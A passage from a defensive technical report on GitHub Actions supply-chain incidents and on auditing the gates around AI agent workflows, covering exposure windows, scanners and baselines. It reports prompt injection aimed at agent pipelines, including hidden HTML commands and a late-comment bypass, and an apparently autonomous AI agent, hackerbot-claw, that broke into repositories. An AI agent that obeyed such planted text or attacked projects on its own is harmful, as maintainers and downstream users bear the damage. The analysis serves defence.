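The token was still most likely stolen through the suspected cache attack. The nightly failures match the behavior of a known tool for attacking caches, the misused token belonged to the nightly workflow, and a week before the release someone claimed to have a working npm token. A leak from a developer's computer could explain the stolen token but not the strange failures. The case is strong evidence that the configuration was dangerous, but weaker evidence of how the theft happened.

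### Measuring the exposure window

Cline used "exposure window" for two different periods. In its post-mortem, the window is the eight hours during which people could install the unauthorised version. In its letter to Khan on 11 February, the window runs from 21 December to 9 February, when Cline removed the triage agent. Neither period covers all the time in which an attacker could get or use a credential.

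A fuller definition starts when the gate opened and ends when the maintainers have closed it and revoked every credential behind it. If the gate opened at time *o* and closed at time *c*, and the maintainers revoked the credentials at times *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the exposure window is

*W* = max(*c*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) − *o*.

The exposure can therefore continue until the last credential is revoked. Cline closed the gate and revoked two of its publishing tokens on 9 February but did not revoke the npm token until 17 February.

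| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to removal | 21 December | 9 February | 50 days |
| Report to removal | 1 January | 9 February | 39 days |
| Failed revocation to misuse | 9 February | 17 February | 8 days |
| Unauthorised version available | 17 February, 3:26 am | 17 February, 11:23 am | 7 hours 57 minutes |
| Full exposure window | 21 December | 17 February | 58 days |

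Users of Cline's command-line program mainly need the eight-hour figure, to work out whether they installed the bad version. Cline's own investigators need the 58-day figure, because anything published or changed in that time could involve a stolen credential. Their 11 February audit only covered events up to 9 February, when they believed the window had closed.

In other projects, the date a gate opened can be hard to find. In the invented repository, the gate around the fixing agent opened when the maintainers gave 10 volunteers the triage role, and opened to everyone when they installed the keyword app. The workflow file's history shows neither date. The run logs may also be gone, because GitHub deletes them after 90 days by default. Cline's 58 days fell within that limit, but a project that discovers an open gate after four months will have lost the logs from the first weeks.

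## Gates that were repaired and opened again

An inventory describes a repository only as it was on the day someone made it. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders got past gates that the maintainers of five well-known projects had built or repaired with some care. None of these gates controlled access to an AI agent, but gates that do can fail in the same ways.

### A flaw that came back

Ultralytics, which publishes a popular Python library for computer vision, repaired a workflow flaw that let outsiders run their own commands, but later edits brought the flaw back. ReversingLabs describes the flaw behind the December 2024 attack as "known and previously reported". Workflow files don't link a repaired line to the reason for the repair, so a later editor can simplify a clumsy-looking line without learning why it was written that way.

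According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious release built from the project's poisoned cache stayed up for about 12 hours. Removing it did not fix the pipeline, and a second malicious release appeared three and a half hours later. On 7 December, the attackers uploaded two more using a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

The malicious code mined cryptocurrency, which made it easy to notice. According to Plushcap's summary of Snyk's analysis, it was first detected by the abuse monitoring of Google Colab, a service for running Python code online. Users also reported unusual processor load. Code that only copied passwords might have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), signed build records helped PyPI audit the attack afterwards. The exposure window runs from the edit that undid the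 repair until at least 7 December, three days after the first bad release.

### A fix on one branch

Nx is a JavaScript build tool with several million downloads a week. On 21 August 2025 its team merged a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. The workflow used pull_request_target and put the title straight into a shell script, so a stranger could run commands by putting them in the title.

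According to the Nx team's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), someone described the flaw on X six hours after the merge. Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, identifies that person as Khan. The team saw the post the next afternoon, US Eastern time, and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. The team considered this an extra precaution because the workflow held no secrets.

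Older branches still had copies. At that time, GitHub ran whichever copy was on the branch that a pull request targeted, and the team believes the attacker targeted an old branch on 24 August. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, explains how two conveniences then led to the npm publishing token:

- The repository still had GitHub's original default, under which the title workflow's token could write to the repository.
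- Maintainers could start the publishing workflow by hand, which also meant that a program with that token could start it.

The team had carefully restricted the publishing workflow to its own members, and outsiders' forks could not reach its secrets. But the title workflow ran inside the project's own repository. A reach calculation would have included an arrow from the title workflow to the publishing workflow.

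Malicious versions appeared on 26 August. A user opened an issue about them two hours later, and a team member noticed it after another hour and a half. The packages lacked a signed build record, so the team knew the packages had not come from its pipeline. On 27 August the team reproduced the attack and removed the workflow from the old branches. The gate had been open for almost six days, including nearly five after the team thought the gate was closed.

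Even that clean-up may have been incomplete. GitHub Security Lab calls the repair an "insufficient fix" and names two branches that still held the flawed workflow. Its report is undated, so it could describe those branches in the hours before the clean-up, or the clean-up could have missed them.

Gooding argues that the public post gave attackers a head start. It probably did, but it also got the main branch fixed within a day, and Nx published instructions for private reports only after the attack. The larger mistake was to assume that removing the flaw from one branch removed it from the whole repository. Seven minutes after that removal, the team turned on CodeQL, which found no critical flaw. That result may have been correct for the main branch, but it did not show that the other branches were safe.

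### A team that grew by itself

The reviewdog project publishes actions that post the results of code checks on pull requests. To save its maintainers work, the project used an automated workflow to invite contributors to these actions to join a team with write access. *reviewdog GitHub Actions are compromised* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the team had 118 members by March 2025. Write access was still limited to the team, but almost anyone with an accepted contribution could join it.

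On 11 March someone moved the "v1" tag of a reviewdog action, which users rely on to get the current version, to malicious code for 1 hour and 50 minutes. OSV's *GHSA-qmg3-hpqr-gqvc* (2025) reports that five other reviewdog actions used this tag internally, so they ran the malicious code even for users who had pinned them to an exact version. One of the five was the project's template for new actions, so anyone who had started an action from it could have copied the dependency too.

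In an update on 21 March, Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) reported that the attacker had taken over an existing account rather than joining through an invitation, as first suspected. Gil, Hahami and colleagues, in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, later traced the attack to SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in code. According to SecurityWeek, a SpotBugs maintainer had put a personal token into a workflow in November 2024 to get around a technical problem. An attacker stole the token on 6 December through pull_request_target. The token still worked 95 days later, when the attacker used it to obtain the token of a maintainer who had access to both projects.

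As far as anyone has shown, the attacker therefore didn't get in through the automatic invitations. But the invitations greatly increased the number of accounts an attacker could have stolen to get the same result, so the maintainers were right to stop the invitations and withdraw write access from most contributors.

Nobody raised an alarm that day. The tag moved back to clean code, perhaps because the attacker wanted to hide the change, so the projects that had run the bad version did not know to replace their credentials. Three days later, an attacker used one of those credentials, the tj-actions bot's token, to attack tj-actions/changed-files, an action in more than 23,000 repositories. StepSecurity detected that attack, and on 16 March Khan traced it to reviewdog.

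### A pattern that matched too much

In July 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed that an attacker had used an automatic build of a pull request in CodeBuild, its build service, to steal a token that allowed changes to AWS's own code. AWS (2025) responded by protecting the memory in which builds hold such tokens. It also advised customers to stop building strangers' pull requests automatically and suggested, among other methods, a filter that admits only trusted users.

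Four of AWS's own repositories had such a filter, which Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes as a list of the maintainers' GitHub account numbers. CodeBuild treated the list as a search pattern. The pattern did not mark where each number began and ended, so it matched any longer number that contained a trusted one. If 123456 was trusted, 987123456 would also pass.

GitHub numbers accounts in sequence, and new numbers have nine digits, so any given six-digit ending comes up once in every 1,000,000 new accounts. Wiz estimated that GitHub assigns about 200,000 numbers a day. At that rate, a new number that could pass for a particular maintainer's six-digit number became available roughly every 5 days (1,000,000 ÷ 200,000).

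Wiz obtained an account whose ID matched the filter and used it to start a build in the repository for AWS's JavaScript library. Wiz finds this library in 66% of cloud environments. The memory protection added in July did not cover one process, and Wiz took a token from that process that belonged to a user with administrator rights. Wiz reported this on 25 August, and AWS corrected the filters two days later. In *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), AWS says it confirmed from its logs that nobody else had used the flaw.

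AWS classifies the problem as a mistake in particular projects, not a flaw in CodeBuild. This is accurate, but the mistake is easy to make because the setting looks like a list and works as a pattern. The filter had probably been too loose from the start, because GitHub stopped issuing six-digit numbers many years ago. Reviewers could have read it many times and seen only the names they expected. Testing it with a number that should fail would have exposed the problem.

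### Credentials replaced one at a time

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that many pipelines run automatically. On 28 February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw broke in through a pull_request_target workflow and stole a privileged token. Robert, who analysed the attack on a personal blog, reports that the attacker deleted all of Trivy's releases and published a malicious editor extension.

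On 1 March, Aqua Security disclosed the attack and replaced its credentials, but it acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive". On 19 March, an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to move 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub action to code that stole secrets. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx followed from this one.

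According to the advisory text in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to obtain the new secrets. A complete list of credentials would have kept Aqua from missing one, but it would not have helped if the attacker was collecting the replacements as Aqua created them.

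The condition for a safe replacement is short. Suppose the old credentials stop working at times *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and a new credential comes into use at time *t*. If any of the old ones could be used to obtain the new one, the new one is safe only if

*t* > max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ),

where the maximum covers the old credentials with that power. In practice, the team has to revoke first and issue replacements second, and accept that it can't publish anything in between. A team that replaces credentials one by one avoids the interruption but may hand the attacker a fresh set. Each exposed replacement also extends the exposure window until someone revokes it.

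Aqua says it had contained the second attack by 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but its own list of exposure times shows malicious versions of the action available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. By then the exposure had lasted at least 22 days since the first break-in, and Aqua had twice believed it had dealt with the problem.

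It isn't clear that one attacker did all this. Aqua describes a single attack in several stages and cautiously attributes the March activity to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) lists hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP as separate cases. If they are separate attackers, a stolen credential probably passed from one to the other, which would make it even more important to revoke the credential completely.

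### Causes that recur

| Cause | Where it happened | Why a reviewer could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A later edit undoes the repair | Ultralytics | The edit looks like ordinary tidying |
| Someone applies a fix in one place only | Nx's old branches; CodeBuild's memory protection | The place that the reviewer checks is correct |
| Membership grows automatically | reviewdog | The rule names a team, and the name stays the same |
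| A pattern is looser than its author believed | CodeBuild | The pattern contains exactly the right names |
| Nobody verifies a revocation | Ultralytics, Trivy, and Cline's npm token | The team remembers doing the work |
| People copy a template | reviewdog's template; Anthropic's issue triage example | The flaw arrives with a trusted author's name on it |
| A platform or dependency changes | reviewdog's moved tag; GitHub's faster cache clearing before the Cline incident | Nothing in the project's own files changes |

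The evidence is strongest for unverified revocation, which prolonged three incidents. It is weakest for copied templates, because the reviewdog accounts show that the template was affected but not how many actions were created from it. The table can't show how often each cause occurs in ordinary projects, because it covers attacks that became well known for the damage they did. Most of the causes leave a difference in the configuration that an automated check could flag.

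A platform may improve a default for new projects but leave existing projects on the old setting. Nx still had the old GITHUB_TOKEN setting thirty months after GitHub changed the default for new repositories.

### Platform changes that close gates

GitHub's December 2025 change to pull_request_target closed the route into Nx. Projects with forgotten copies on old branches got this protection without doing anything.

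Other improvements help only the projects that adopt them. In July 2025, less than four weeks before the Nx attack, npm launched a way for pipelines to publish without a stored token. Nx switched all its packages to this method within a day of the attack. If Nx had switched in early August and deleted the old token, the attacker would have found no npm token to steal, though the flawed workflow would still have given them write access to the repository.

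Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy* reports that Trivy enabled GitHub's immutable releases on 4 March, before the attack. This setting stops anyone from moving a published version's tag. The only tag the attacker left alone, 0.35.0, dates from after that change. Aqua also suggests that the setting protected the tag, but offers a second possible explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was using as a base, so changing it would have drawn attention. Aqua suspects that the attacker then used immutable releases to lock the malicious versions in place. GitHub's page showed an "Immutable" badge beside each one.

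### What AI had to do with it

AI plays a minor part in these cases. Xebia found the note "Generated with Claude Code" attached to Nx's flawed workflow, and concluded that none of the people who handled it knew its trigger was dangerous. The malicious Nx packages also tried to use AI tools on victims' computers to search for files. Ultralytics makes AI software, but its pipeline failed in an ordinary way. The accounts of the reviewdog and CodeBuild failures describe no role for an AI agent.

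An AI agent seems to have carried out the first Trivy attack. The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on a Claude model, and BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* says the attacker used OpenClaw to find and attack targets. According to StepSecurity, the account's public description mentioned an index of nine classes of workflow flaw. The attacker targeted seven major repositories less than two weeks before the prt-scan campaign began, and ran code in at least four of them.

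One of the seven had a workflow that ran Claude, and hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection there, which Orca Security lists as detected and blocked. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how well agents resist such attacks, but this attacker clearly had more success exploiting ordinary script flaws.

The causes carry over to agents because most of them take effect before the agent starts. Suppose the maintainers of the invented repository repair the "agent-fix" gate by requiring write access from whoever applies the label. If they later give write access automatically to every volunteer who has closed 50 issues, the gate will reopen as reviewdog's did. Or suppose their workflow mistakenly tests whether the applied label's name contains "agent-fix" instead of whether it matches exactly. If a maintainer creates an "agent-fix-failed" label for issues the agent could not solve, the agent will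 restart each time someone applies it. The old-branch problem does not carry over to this agent, since GitHub reads workflows for issue events only from the default branch.

Automated attackers also leave less time for a periodic review to find a mistake. According to BoostSecurity Labs, the hackerbot-claw campaign lasted about 37 hours. At Nx, attackers stole the token three days after the faulty workflow was merged. Even a careful quarterly review would probably have missed the whole episode.

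### Whether the gates opened quietly

It is tempting to say that gates like these open quietly. In most of the five cases, someone could have seen a sign.

| Case | How long the gate was open | Visible sign | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | From an edit in 2024 until at least 7 December | An earlier report of the flaw; high processor load | Google Colab's monitoring, then users |
| Nx | Almost 6 days | A public post on the first evening; unsigned packages | Khan, then users |
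| reviewdog | Team access until mid-March 2025, start unknown; bad tag for under 2 hours | A team of 118; stolen secrets in public run logs | Khan, 5 days after the tag moved |
| CodeBuild | Until 27 August 2025, start unknown | The filter, on a public settings page | Wiz |
| Trivy | At least 22 days | Deleted releases; tags with impossible dates; images without a matching release | Trivy's team, then outside researchers |

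The moved reviewdog tag came closest to going unnoticed. Gil and colleagues found that GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for organisations on the free plan, so a maintainer who checked the log would not have seen the move. The run logs of affected public projects contained the stolen secrets in encoded form, but only those projects had a reason to read the logs.

CodeBuild's filter was visible, but to understand it, a reader had to know that CodeBuild would treat it as a pattern.

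During the second Trivy attack, users saw a normal scan because the malicious code ran first and then let the real scanner finish. The attack was easier to notice in the project's repository, where the attacker's commits were dated as early as 2021 but built on code from March 2026, and lacked the signatures of the originals. The images of 22 March, as Robert (2026) notes, had no matching release on GitHub, which anyone comparing images with releases could have spotted.

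The Nx team saw the first sign within a day but misjudged it. The attacker later deleted the pull request and the publishing run, but traces of both remained in GitHub's audit log, where nobody read them for three days. During that time, the attacker published the malicious packages. Once someone pointed out the suspicious commit, the team took 32 minutes to connect it to that activity.

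## Checking the configuration for gates that have weakened

At Ultralytics, Nx and reviewdog, the gate weakened through a change to a file, a branch or a team. A program can find changes like these if it has an approved earlier state to compare with. The work has four steps:

1. Scan the workflow files, and fix or explain whatever the scanner finds.
2. Record the approved files and settings as a baseline.
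3. Compare the current state with the baseline at every change to a workflow, and also once a day.
4. Send the differences that matter to a named person, with a deputy for holidays.

The scan comes first because a baseline recorded before it would list existing flaws as approved. The daily comparison is for settings, which people can change without a pull request.

### How a scanner for agent workflows works

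In May 2026 Wang and colleagues presented TaintAWI, a scanner built for workflows that run AI agents. It uses taint analysis, which marks data that an outsider can influence and follows it through a program. TaintAWI needs to know five things about a workflow:

- **Sources:** text that outsiders can write, such as issue titles, comments and branch names.
- **Prompts:** the inputs through which an action passes text to a model.
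- **Outputs:** the model's answers, where later steps can use them.
- **Sinks:** commands that change something, such as editing an issue or pushing code.
- **Guards:** settings and conditions that keep outsiders from starting the agent.

TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph of how data moves between steps and jobs. If marked text reaches a prompt, the scanner also marks the model's answer, because the workflow file doesn't show what the model will do with the text. It flags a flaw if outsiders' text reaches an agent that has tools, or if a marked answer reaches a sink. It then drops any case where a guard keeps outsiders away.

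The researchers built the list of prompts and outputs from their survey of 1,033 candidate AI actions, of which 453 accept a prompt from the workflow and 371 pass an answer to later steps. They ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, which took about 12 minutes. It reported 519 flaws. The researchers read each workflow and judged 496 of the flaws exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown. Only 26 maintainers had replied when the paper came out, but 24 of the cases they answered ended in a fix or an acceptance.

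In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from a later step that trusted the model's answer. GitHub's AI Inference, which cannot run shell commands or push code, accounts for 393 cases. An action whose model has no tools can therefore still be dangerous if the next step puts the model's answer into a command.

The study also provides better evidence about copied templates than the reviewdog case. GitHub's official template for summarising new issues used to insert the model's answer directly into a shell command. GitHub fixed it in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used the old version.

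### What TaintAWI misses

Precision accounts for false alarms but not missed flaws, so the researchers also sampled 400 alerts that four other tools had raised and TaintAWI had not. They found 13 real flaws, or about 3%. If that rate held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed roughly 65 to 190 flaws, depending on how much the other tools' alerts overlap. This rough estimate leaves out any flaws that all five tools missed.

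TaintAWI counts a "trusted-label gate" as an effective guard, but a workflow file doesn't show who can apply the label. TaintAWI would probably leave the fixing agent's workflow in the invented repository out of its report because that workflow has a condition on the "agent-fix" label.

This filter helps find flaws quickly by cutting the number of reports from 881 to 519. But the 362 workflows it removes all have gates, and each gate works only if it covers what the maintainers think it covers. Most of these workflows rely on an action's own sender check, and 56 have a condition in the workflow file. Maintainers should check those 56 first, because such conditions are easy to bypass.

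Wang and colleagues advise workflow authors to pass the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. This removes the path that TaintAWI detects, but the agent still reads text that a stranger may have written. Daelman found that Claude remained open to attack when it fetched the text with its own tools, so a project could clear the warning while much of the risk remains.

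### What the general scanners catch

Three widely used tools check workflow files for ordinary flaws. zizmor is an open-source scanner for GitHub Actions, CodeQL is GitHub's code scanner, and Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades a repository's security practices.

| | zizmor | CodeQL for Actions | OpenSSF Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.29.0, the newest in August 2026 | 2.26.3, from August 2026 | Code from May 2025, the version in the published test |
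| pull_request_target with an outsider's code | Flags the trigger, whatever follows it | Yes | Yes, if the workflow checks out the pull request |
| Code that can change after approval | No specific check | Yes, since 2.26.2 | No |
| Poisoned caches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token permissions that are too broad | Yes | Yes, if the file sets none | Yes, mainly a missing list |
| Outsiders' text in an agent's prompt | No | Only with added rules | No |
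| Who can apply a trigger label | No | No | No |

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) provides the best published measurement of how many weaknesses scanners miss. It compares several scanners against hand-labelled weaknesses in 54 workflows. For broad permissions, injection and privileged triggers, zizmor missed 29% of the weaknesses and Scorecard missed 40%. About 60% of zizmor's warnings in these categories were false alarms, compared with 39% of Scorecard's.

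Of the 52 weaknesses in those categories, 35 were broad permissions and only 3 were privileged triggers, so the test gives little evidence of how often either tool misses a dangerous trigger. It used mid-2025 versions of the tools and left out CodeQL because the researchers could not run its workflow checks locally.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeQL on agent workflows after telling it which inputs were prompts. It found 76 of the 496 confirmed flaws, all among the 103 in which outsiders' text reached an agent with tools. It missed the flaws that ran only through a model's answer, for which the researchers had given it no rules. GitHub has since added a CodeQL check for untrusted text in a model's system prompt, but it covers JavaScript programs, not workflow files.

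Before August 2026, CodeQL treated a job as protected if it had to wait for approval through a protected environment. Since version 2.26.2, it no longer does so where the content could change between the check and its use (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support*, 2026). Version 2.26.3, released two weeks later, also in August, accounts for the new limits on cache writes by warning only about triggers that can still write to the default branch's cache (GitHub, 2026). A reviewer should search separately for workflows that opt out of those limits.

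A scanner can also fall behind the platform. In September 2025 GitHub began to accept YAML anchors, which let an author write a block of a workflow once and reuse it. According to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026), zizmor could analyse workflows with anchors only on a best-effort basis until repairs were finished the following spring. If a workflow with anchors got a clean result that winter, it may be because zizmor could not fully read the file.

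Scanners need the same care as other programs with access to a repository. zizmor's *Release Notes* warn that version 1.27.0 could print the user's GitHub credentials in its logs. Anyone who gave that version a token should check the logs and replace the token.

### The Cordyceps scan

In June 2026 the security company Novee reported a class of flaws it called Cordyceps. An outsider's comment or pull request starts a workflow with few rights, and a second workflow with more rights uses the result without checking it. SecurityWeek's *Exploitable CI/CD Vulnerabilities Expose Millions of Repositories to Hijacking* quotes Novee as saying that "every individual piece is working as designed" and that the flaw lies in how the pieces fit together.

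Novee scanned about 30,000 repositories, flagged 654 and confirmed more than 300 as fully exploitable, according to *A free GitHub account was all it took*, a summary by the university security centre UT Austin RSOC.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of those scanned | 654 ÷ 30,000 | 2.2% |
| Confirmed, of those scanned | More than 300 ÷ 30,000 | At least 1.0% |
| Confirmed, of those flagged | More than 300 ÷ 654 | At least 46% |

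Novee chose repositories it considered "high-impact", so the 1% does not apply to GitHub as a whole. Small projects may have weaker gates, or too little automation to have this problem. The remaining 350 or so flagged repositories could be false alarms or cases that Novee could not confirm. The figures also don't include any flaws the scan missed in the other 29,000. Novee sells security testing, so it has an interest in alarming numbers. Its claim that coding agents have spread such patterns to millions of repositories goes well beyond what it scanned. Still, the confirmed projects include software from Microsoft, Google, Apache and Cloudflare, which have their own security teams.

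For comparison, Wang and colleagues confirmed flaws in 440 of 10,792 repositories, or 4.1%. All 10,792 used AI actions, and the flaws were of a different kind, so the two rates don't show that agents make a pipeline four times as risky.

### Settings to export and events to watch

Much of what determines a gate's scope is outside the workflow files on the default branch. GitHub's audit log, which records administrative changes in an organisation, covers some of it.

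| What a file scan leaves out | What to export | Audit-log events |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation defaults | Default GITHUB_TOKEN permissions; whether workflows may approve pull requests | `org.set_default_workflow_permissions`, `org.set_workflow_permission_can_approve_pr` |
| Team membership | Every person in each team, and the team's role in each repository | `team.add_member`, `team.update_repository_permission` |
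| Installed apps | Each app's permissions and repositories | `integration_installation.create`, `integration_installation.repositories_added` |
| Old branches | The workflow files on every branch | None that is sufficient; compare the files |
| Chains in which each file is sound | A graph of which runs can start or feed which others | None; recalculate reach |

Before relying on an event, an administrator should change the setting in a test organisation and check that the alert arrives. Exports are still necessary because an event shows only that something changed. If a permissive default dates from 2019, the log will have no recent event for it.

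The team export should list each team's members as well as its name, or it would miss a team that grows, as reviewdog's did. On GitHub, a team can also contain other teams that inherit its access, so someone can gain rights in a repository by joining a team that the repository's access page doesn't list.

Old branches have mattered less since GitHub changed `pull_request_target` in December 2025. But a push to an old branch still runs that branch's own workflows, and someone with write access can choose an old branch when starting a workflow by hand.

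The job that exports these settings needs a credential that can read administration data. It should run in a separate repository that has no agents and has its own list of permitted editors. Otherwise someone who can weaken a gate might also be able to edit the check that would report it.

### Organisation-wide controls

GitHub's newer controls let administrators set some gates once for many repositories. Since August 2025, an organisation's Actions policy can block specific actions and require workflows to pin actions to a full commit hash. The 2026 policies can also limit who and what may start a run.

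An administrator can select which repositories these policies cover using custom properties, which are labels such as "production" that the organisation gives its repositories. This saves work, but GitHub then enforces a policy only on repositories whose properties match. A new repository without the property may have no protection, and changing a property can remove a gate without any edit to the policy, so the baseline should include each repository's properties as well as the policies.

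In the invented repository, a policy could let only the 4 maintainers and 10 volunteers trigger the fixing agent's workflow. If an app then applied the "agent-fix" label, GitHub would refuse to run the workflow. The workflow would still run for a label applied with a maintainer's personal token, so a policy on senders also needs a list of the people and programs that use each account.

### Recording the baseline

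A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) urged maintainers in March to measure their repositories against the OSPS Baseline, a set of minimum security practices from OpenSSF. It is a good source of settings to check, but it is the same for every project. Each project also needs its own baseline that records its decisions, including who is meant to pass each gate.

For each workflow that runs an agent or shares something with one, the baseline should hold:

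- a hash of the file on each branch, which changes if anyone edits the file
- the exact version of every action it uses
- the configuration files of any bots that can start it
- the exported settings, with every person and app listed
- the approved reach and the credentials of the run
- the version and rule set of the scanner
- the name of the person who approved the entry, the date and the reason

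Exceptions need the most explanation, because without a recorded reason a later reviewer can't tell whether one is deliberate or forgotten. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* recommends a documented purpose, an owner and a risk review for each use of the setting that lets the checkout step fetch an outsider's code. An asterisk in a list of permitted users should have all three as well.

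### A one-line change in the invented repository

Suppose the invented project has removed its keyword app and decided that the 10 volunteers may start the fixing agent, so the approved reach is 14 people. A maintainer then switches the sorting agent from the GITHUB_TOKEN to an app's token so that its "agent-fix" labels take effect. The next comparison finds these differences:

| Item | Baseline | Current state |
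|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent's token for labels | GITHUB_TOKEN | App token |
| Installed apps | None | One app that can edit issues |
| Stored secrets | Model key | Model key and the app's private key |
| Fixing agent's workflow file | Approved hash | Same hash |
| Reach of the sorting agent | Anyone | Anyone |
| Reach of the fixing agent | 14 people | Anyone with a GitHub account |

A rule that flags this change looks at pairs of workflows. Call the first one *A* and the second one *B*. The rule raises an alert when all three conditions hold:

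1. *A* can create an event that starts *B*.
2. *A*'s credential allows that event to start a run.
3. Someone who can start *A* is outside *B*'s approved reach.

Before the change, the first and third conditions held. The second failed because most events caused by the GITHUB_TOKEN don't start a new run, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*. The app token satisfies the second condition. The rule has to treat `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` as exceptions because the GITHUB_TOKEN can start runs through them, as the Nx attack showed.

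If the maintainers use ordinary code to restrict the sorting agent to a fixed list of labels that leaves out "agent-fix", the first condition is no longer met, so the alert clears and the app token can stay.

Neither specialised check would reliably find this problem. TaintAWI would probably report the sorting agent both before and after the change, since a stranger's text reaches its prompt either way. zizmor has checked for dangerous uses of app tokens since version 1.25.0, and might warn if the token covered more repositories than necessary. But if the maintainer narrowed the token to satisfy that check, the label would still start the fixing agent.

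### Alerts that someone will read

Important warnings from a scanner can be hard to find among minor ones. Lusk (2026), in *I Scanned 1,000 of GitHub's Most-Starred Repos*, reports 24,423 findings, of which 23,850 concerned actions that workflows had not pinned to an exact commit. Only 20 findings, about one in 1,200, were critical. Of the 777 repositories with workflows, 713 had at least one finding, so knowing that a project has warnings does little to distinguish a dangerous project from a safe one.

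GitHub (2025) removed CodeQL's check for unpinned actions from the default set because it was imprecise and produced so many alerts. GitHub also automatically closed the existing alerts for projects that used only the default set. This was a sensible way to reduce noise, but a maintainer tracking the number of open alerts would have seen it fall even though nobody had fixed the unpinned actions.

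A change in who can start an agent is a better reason to interrupt someone. Such changes are rare, and the alert can state what changed and why: "Anyone with a GitHub account can now start the fixing agent. Yesterday, only 14 people could. The sorting agent's new app token caused the change." The recipient can act on that without knowing how taint analysis works.

Reach alone is not enough, however. Once anyone can start an agent, its reach cannot grow further, so a maintainer could give the public sorting agent a token that changes code without causing an alert. The comparison should therefore also cover the run's powers, meaning its credentials, its permissions and the caches it can write to. If *R* is the reach and *P* the set of powers, an alert is due when

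*R*(now) ⊄ *R*(approved) or *P*(now) ⊄ *P*(approved),

that is, when either set contains something that nobody approved. At Cline, the second half of this rule would have applied on the day the public triage agent arrived, provided that the inventory included the shared cache.

This method gives no warning if the graph is missing an arrow. A scanner that doesn't account for the project's intentions may still find the flaw. Unpinned actions are also a real risk, as Trivy's users found when an attacker moved its tags. Scanner warnings can go on a list for weekly review, while reports of unapproved reach or powers go to the named person at once.

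That person will sometimes decide the new state is fine and update the baseline. A tired maintainer may do the same just to clear the alert, so an update that widens a gate should require a second maintainer's approval and a written reason. Under this rule, the sorting agent's app token would have required two people to agree that any stranger may start an agent that changes code.

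## Testing gates from outside and watching who starts runs

Comparing settings with a baseline works only if the baseline covers everything that matters. If the maintainers forgot that a bot can apply labels, the calculated reach will be too small and no alert will follow. A negative test avoids this problem. Someone with no rights in the repository tries a harmless action that a gate should refuse, then checks whether GitHub allowed it.

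In the invented repository, only the 4 maintainers and 10 volunteers may start the fixing agent. A tester with a new GitHub account opens an issue titled "Fix a typo in the README". If the keyword app is still installed, it adds the "agent-fix" label and the agent starts, so the tester finds the reopened gate even without knowing that the app exists.

### One test for each question

| Question | Test | Failure |
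|---|---|---|
| Who may start it? | An account without rights opens an issue, comments on it and sends a fork pull request | The agent step runs |
| Whose text does it read? | The same account posts a comment with an unusual, harmless word, and a maintainer then starts the agent | The word is in the prompt, though the gate should have excluded the comment |
| Which credentials does it hold? | In a test repository, a step just before the agent lists the available credentials by name only | The list includes a credential that the inventory does not |
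| What may it change? | In a test repository, a plain script with the agent's token tries to add a label, push a branch and write to the cache | A change succeeds that the inventory rules out |

The first test is easy to misread. When a workflow's condition is false, GitHub still lists a run but marks the job as skipped, which counts as a pass. If the check is inside the agent action, the job starts and runs until it reaches the agent. The check blocks the agent, but earlier steps have already run, and one of them may have logged in to a cloud service.

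Outsiders are supposed to be able to start some runs, but without secrets. A runner can also hold cloud and publishing credentials, so testing only for GitHub's stored secrets is not enough. Every run also has a GITHUB_TOKEN, and GitHub prints its permissions near the top of each job's log. For an outsider's run, these should be read-only unless the inventory lists a reason for write access.

In the second test, the tester should check the prompt, because a model can read a word without mentioning it. The tester should also post a second comment after the maintainer starts the run, because Jha's attack on Claude Code Action got late text past the cutoff. The fourth test uses a script because an agent might decline to push a branch even when its token allows it.

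Each test also needs a counterpart that should succeed, because a broken workflow passes every negative test. If a maintainer applies "agent-fix" and nothing happens, the workflow may be disabled or the model key may have expired.

### Text that people cannot see

The test word should also go into a part of the comment that GitHub does not display. In November 2026, rulestack, an account on the developer site DEV Community, described 83 issues, pull requests and comments with commands hidden in HTML, aimed at the pipelines of 61 repositories. The account credited the finding to the security company Radware.

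The count covers only attempts, 83 across 61 repositories, or about 1.4 each. It doesn't include how many agents read or obeyed the commands, so we can't use it to work out how many of the projects had an open gate. The attempts do show that a maintainer who reads an issue on GitHub's website before approving it may not see the same text as the agent.

### Which account and which repository

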